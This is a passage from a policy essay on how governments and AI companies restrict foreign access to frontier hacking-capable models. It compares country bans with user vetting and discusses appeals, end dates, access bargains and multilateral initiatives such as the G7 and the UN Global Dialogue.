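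Nobody has measured well how much international cooperation is lost to access limits, either. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, say that export controls and technological blockades make countries less able and less willing to take part in AI safety governance. Most of the paper's contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, and Beijing's willingness to talk in 2026 is some evidence against the claim. Since both the protection a restriction provides and the cooperation it loses are so uncertain, it makes sense to look for terms that would preserve more cooperation without giving up much protection.

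### Criteria, capabilities and equal treatment

Publishing criteria means saying in advance which abilities lead to a limit and what a user must show to get past it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) comes fairly close, promising "clear, objective criteria", such as identity verification, for deciding who can use its more capable hacking tools. Lutnick's letter of 12 June did not explain the restriction, and the threshold in the American executive order is classified.

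Governments have a reason for some of this secrecy, because attackers could learn from a detailed test what to fake. They could still publish the type of ability they are worried about, the evidence an applicant needs and the time a decision should take, while keeping the test questions secret. Woodward and Rogoyski also want governments to consult allies before imposing a restriction. Consultation would have helped in June even if the criteria had stayed vague.

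A limit tied to a capability restricts a dangerous function no matter who asks for it. The schoolteacher in Tehran could plan her lessons, but nobody could get working attack code without further checks. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) applies the same principle to developers. He proposes binding duties only for models that are trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and also show abilities well beyond those of earlier models. The duties would cover loss of human control and misuse for biological, cyber or military harm, and governments would decide everything else for themselves.

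Stauffacher takes banking regulation as his model. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments agreed on extra rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left ordinary banking to national regulators. They identified those banks by size and by a judgement of how hard each would be to replace. Stauffacher argues that rivals can negotiate duties defined this way because they apply equally to American, Chinese and European models. That seems right, though only American and Chinese developers are likely to meet the threshold today, so most other governments would give up nothing by agreeing to equal treatment.

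Equal treatment means that a company or government puts domestic users through the same checks as foreign users. By the reasoning in the earlier worked example about motives, this also does more than any other feature to make a safety argument believable.

Project Glasswing shows how a rule that is equal on paper can look unequal from abroad. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, it said an attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of the countries, citing the Financial Times, which described them as friendly to the United States. Eight are in Europe, and the other six are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, India, Japan and South Korea. None of the 14 is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.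 Indonesia has about 280 million people, so a payments system there could easily meet the stated test. Anthropic says it intends to reach many more countries, and some of the chosen companies supply software to the rest of the world. Until the list widens, though, an Indonesian official can reasonably suspect that good relations with the United States were also a criterion.

OpenAI has also started with the United States and its close allies. In April it began briefing members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, to get them vetted for its hacking model, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* commits $1 billion in subsidised access for defenders with few resources, "starting with the United States". Equal treatment allows unequal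 subsidies, and an American company may sensibly begin with American water utilities, but a Kenyan utility willing to pay must be able to apply on the same terms.

### End dates and appeals

With an end date, a restriction lapses unless someone renews it and gives reasons. Anthropic forecasts that other developers will have models like Mythos Preview by June 2027 at the latest. If that is right, keeping the model from defenders after then would protect very little, so June 2027 would be a natural end date. Anthropic instead set a condition, saying in early June that general release had to wait for safeguards that no developer had yet built. A condition suits the danger better than a date, because safeguards may take longer than anyone expects. But the company decides when it has met the condition, so outsiders can't hold the company to it.

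A company could combine the two by promising to review the restriction every six months and publish the result. In Fearon's terms, this would tie the company's hands a little, because it would have to defend each renewal in public.

An appeal process requires a stated reason, a chance to send further evidence, and a second decision by someone who did not make the first. The paying subscriber in New Zealand who reportedly lost his Claude account after showing Russian documents needed such a process. Woodward and Rogoyski include remedies among the assurances that dependent states should seek.

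Governments will resist appeals to an outside body more than companies do. During the biological weapons talks, Western states refused to let an international panel overturn their export denials, and the US government would probably refuse again. An American review body that had to hear foreign applicants and answer within 30 days would be easier to get. It would leave the final decision with the US government and still correct obvious mistakes.

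### Something in return

The most direct offer is assured access to frontier models. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* came out of a workshop that Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment held five days after the June ban. The paper suggests that many countries could manage with less advanced AI for most purposes but would still want the best models for a few. The United States could guarantee them access to those models in exchange for safety and security commitments.

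The memo lists three obstacles:

- Many governments do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner.
- The exchange works best with countries that have something Washington wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy, and it is unclear what the others could offer.
- Commitments about catastrophic risk mean little to governments that are more worried about jobs and development.

The third obstacle affects the whole argument because, according to the memo, large cross-border dangers had never been central to debates about AI sovereignty, and the main foreign reaction to the June ban was alarm at an American "kill switch". If governments gave catastrophic risk little thought before they were excluded, exclusion can't be the main reason they give it little thought now. An access bargain might get them to sign without persuading them that the risk is serious.

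Stauffacher also pairs duties with access, but he wants rich countries to help others adapt open models, pool computing power by region, and pay for open models as public goods. One such model is Apertus, which Swiss universities released with its weights, data and training methods. He thinks most nations will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. He says access must be "real, funded, and early", drawing on the disappointments of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

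His offer would help a health ministry a lot if it needs a model in its own language. It would do little for a bank that wants to use Mythos to check its defences, and the June ban provoked the bank's kind of complaint. The two proposals would therefore suit different countries, and a serious negotiation would probably need both.

Foreign cyber defenders have the strongest claim to frontier access, because their work advances the restriction's stated purpose. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that developers keep national cyber agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and incident responders in allied states connected even when a government restricts general access. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reports that Group of Seven leaders discussed a similar idea at Evian in June, a "trusted partners" scheme to give other nations access to advanced American models,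 though RUSI says they did not take up the ban itself. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued in The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) that safe use of the best models was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are connected.

That argument applies to Brazil's banks as well as Germany's, but the scheme apparently would not cover Brazil's. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes the scheme's purpose as building cyber defences against rivals such as China. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* calls it a compromise between American restrictions and European pressure. It could work well to calm allies, but Chatham House expects it to increase fears elsewhere of a gap between countries with access and those without. A country outside the scheme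 would have one more reason to think that safety depends on who its allies are.

### Letting outsiders test the models

Foreign evaluators could give developers safety information in return for access. A Brookings essay makes this case for African safety researchers. It uses "open access" to include staged releases and access over the internet as well as downloadable weights. Outsiders can examine a shared model for faults and retrain it to behave more safely. Developers mostly test in English, so a model might give harmful help in Swahili or Zulu that it would refuse to give in English. African teams could specialise in finding such failures, which would give companies a reason to grant them access.

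Access to models currently depends on the companies' goodwill. Sienka Dounia, an AI alignment researcher, told the essay's author that he meets scepticism when he asks for it.

People can use open-weight models without asking permission, but they still need computers to run them. The essay cites a survey of African data scientists on the platform Zindi, in which 1 per cent had their own graphics processors, the chips that run AI models, and 4 per cent paid to use them in the cloud. The other 95 per cent relied on ordinary laptops or on free services with tight limits. One Nvidia A100, an older chip, cost about 75 per cent of a year's income per person in Kenya. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. Even at the A100's price, 64 chips would cost about 48 years of an average Kenyan's income, excluding electricity.

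For most African researchers, a hosted model with free credits and fewer safeguards would be more useful than a download. It would also be safer, because the company could see what they did with it. The company could still withdraw access from anyone whose findings it disliked, so the researchers would need a contract that protects their right to publish.

### What New Delhi and Geneva offered

Governments have already endorsed wider access in general terms. Ninety countries, including the United States and China, support the declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published in February. The declaration takes note of a charter to promote access to "foundational AI resources", which it describes as "voluntary and non-binding". Less than four months later, the US government barred all citizens of nearly every other signatory, including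 Russia, Iran, Cuba and Ethiopia, from two American models. This did not breach the declaration, which made no promise that an excluded country could cite.

The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, a week after the ban ended. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs' summary, in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, calls access to relevant technologies essential but stresses building "capacity, not access alone". The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in written submissions before the meeting, while most other groups ranked safety highest.

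Money would make the offer more concrete. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries (Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres*). Stauffacher counts 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that belong to none of the main AI governance initiatives. An even split of the fund would give each about $25 million. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country needs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run capable models on its own infrastructure, so $25 million might pay for a small start.

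Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, are doubtful about the talks. The UN has no authority to turn them into enforceable commitments, and the United States, whose companies and officials control most of the access in question, stayed away or on the margins. They also dispute the assumption that more access to AI is always good, since it may mainly benefit the companies selling a risky and unreliable technology. This matters when designing a bargain, because a government that doesn't want more AI gains nothing from assured access and might prefer a say in the rules.

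An earlier and more ambitious proposal for the meeting, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), recommended a negotiated roadmap that links a common way of evaluating frontier models to equitable access. Governments could take this up at the next Dialogue in New York in May 2027, but without the United States, they would be negotiating over models they don't control.

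### Would anyone believe the promise?

The European Union spent weeks negotiating for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it in early June, but the American directive took it away days later, according to Chatham House. Any official who remembers this will wonder whether American assurances are reliable.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and has since kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States.

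A government has less reason to accept a bargain if it doubts that Washington will keep its promise. In the invented example used earlier, American access was worth 60 more to a government than its best alternative, and inspections were a burden of 30 on the same scale. If the government expects to bear that burden even if Washington breaks its promise, it should accept only if it thinks the promise is more likely than not to hold.

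A contract offers limited assurance, because a company can't serve a customer if its own government orders it not to. The company could still pay compensation, or give notice where the order allows. The surest assurance is something the provider can't take back. A country would keep downloaded weights, trained engineers and repaired software even if Washington changed its policy, which is a good reason to provide access early, as Stauffacher insists. Frontier access over the internet can always be revoked, so governments will probably discount it heavily regardless of the treaty's terms.

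### The danger of letting more people in

Wider access also gives more people the chance to misuse a model or copy it through distillation. Vetting can't remove that risk, because good and bad requests often look the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing software or from someone who has stolen it.

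Approving more organisations increases the risk that someone will steal or abuse an account. If each organisation has a one in a thousand chance of this each year, the annual chance of at least one case is about 18 per cent with 200 organisations, and a case is practically certain with 10,000. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools.

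Companies can still limit the damage after they approve a user. OpenAI blocks even vetted defenders from using its models to steal credentials, deploy malware or attack other people's systems, and it requires stronger account security from individuals who use its most permissive models. It may also restrict customers whose use it can't see, such as those who ask it to keep no records. These measures work less well against distillation, since a patient user can spread ordinary-looking questions over many accounts. The best defense of wider access is that the added exposure is temporary. If rivals will match the model within a year, some of the misuse would have happened later anyway.

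Identity checks cost money, and people evade them with forged papers or by naming an employer they don't work for. The cost looks manageable for a frontier developer. If 300,000 people apply, the company wrongly refuses 5 per cent of them and each appeal takes three hours, the appeals would occupy about 25 full-time staff for a year. Evasion is the more serious problem, but people evade country lists too, so the main question is which check is harder to evade.

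### A hacking model under two sets of rules

Suppose a company releases a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company could refuse users in certain countries and admit everyone else, or it could vet every user who wants the hacking functions, wherever they live. In both cases, it hosts the model and monitors it equally well.

In a hypothetical case, 100,000 defenders and 1,000 attackers want access, and the banned countries contain 30,000 of the defenders and 600 of the attackers. Under the country ban, honest defenders there give up, while half the attackers get in through a VPN, a borrowed phone or a front company. The ban therefore lets in 300 attackers from banned countries and all 400 from permitted countries, where nobody checks them. Vetting in all countries refuses 5 per cent of defenders and admits 10 per cent of attackers.

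| Rule | Defenders refused | Attackers admitted | Reasonable complaint from an excluded government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country ban | 30,000 | 700 | Its hospitals are refused whatever they do, while criminals elsewhere face no check |
| Vetting | 5,000 | 100 | A foreign company judges its citizens, and may find unfamiliar documents suspicious |
| Both | 33,500 | 70 | Its defenders could pass the check but may not take it |

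Vetting does better than the ban on both counts, and would have to admit 70 per cent of attackers to let in as many as the ban does. Few supporters of country lists would find this comparison fair, because a company can use both. OpenAI, for example, vets its cyber defenders and keeps its country list. In this case, adding the ban to vetting keeps out 30 more attackers and refuses 28,500 more defenders, or 950 for every additional attacker stopped.

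Excluding the 950 small defenders might be worth it, because a single state hacking unit could do more damage than they would prevent, and a cautious company has good reason to weigh the worst case heavily. But the figure of 30 is based on the assumption that getting past the ban and getting past the vetting are unrelated. A spy agency that can set up a convincing front company in Singapore can probably do both. If the attackers who can get past the vetting can also get past the ban, the ban stops no additional attackers and the defenders lose access for no benefit.

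Under a vetting rule, an excluded government can ask for better recognition of its documents, a local reviewer or a faster appeal, and the company can agree without weakening the check. If the company bans whole countries instead, the government can only ask to be removed from the list. American sanctions would still prevent companies from serving much of Iran, North Korea and Cuba, so people there would be disputing US government policy rather than a company's rule.

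Some bans need published grounds and an appeal for anyone caught by mistake, but no compensation or end date. If a company finds that a particular military unit has used its model to break into hospitals, it can cut the unit off permanently. Few governments besides the unit's own would object, and their trust in safety arguments might well increase. Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule would have been closer to this kind of ban if it had covered only companies with military ties instead of applying to every unsupported region.
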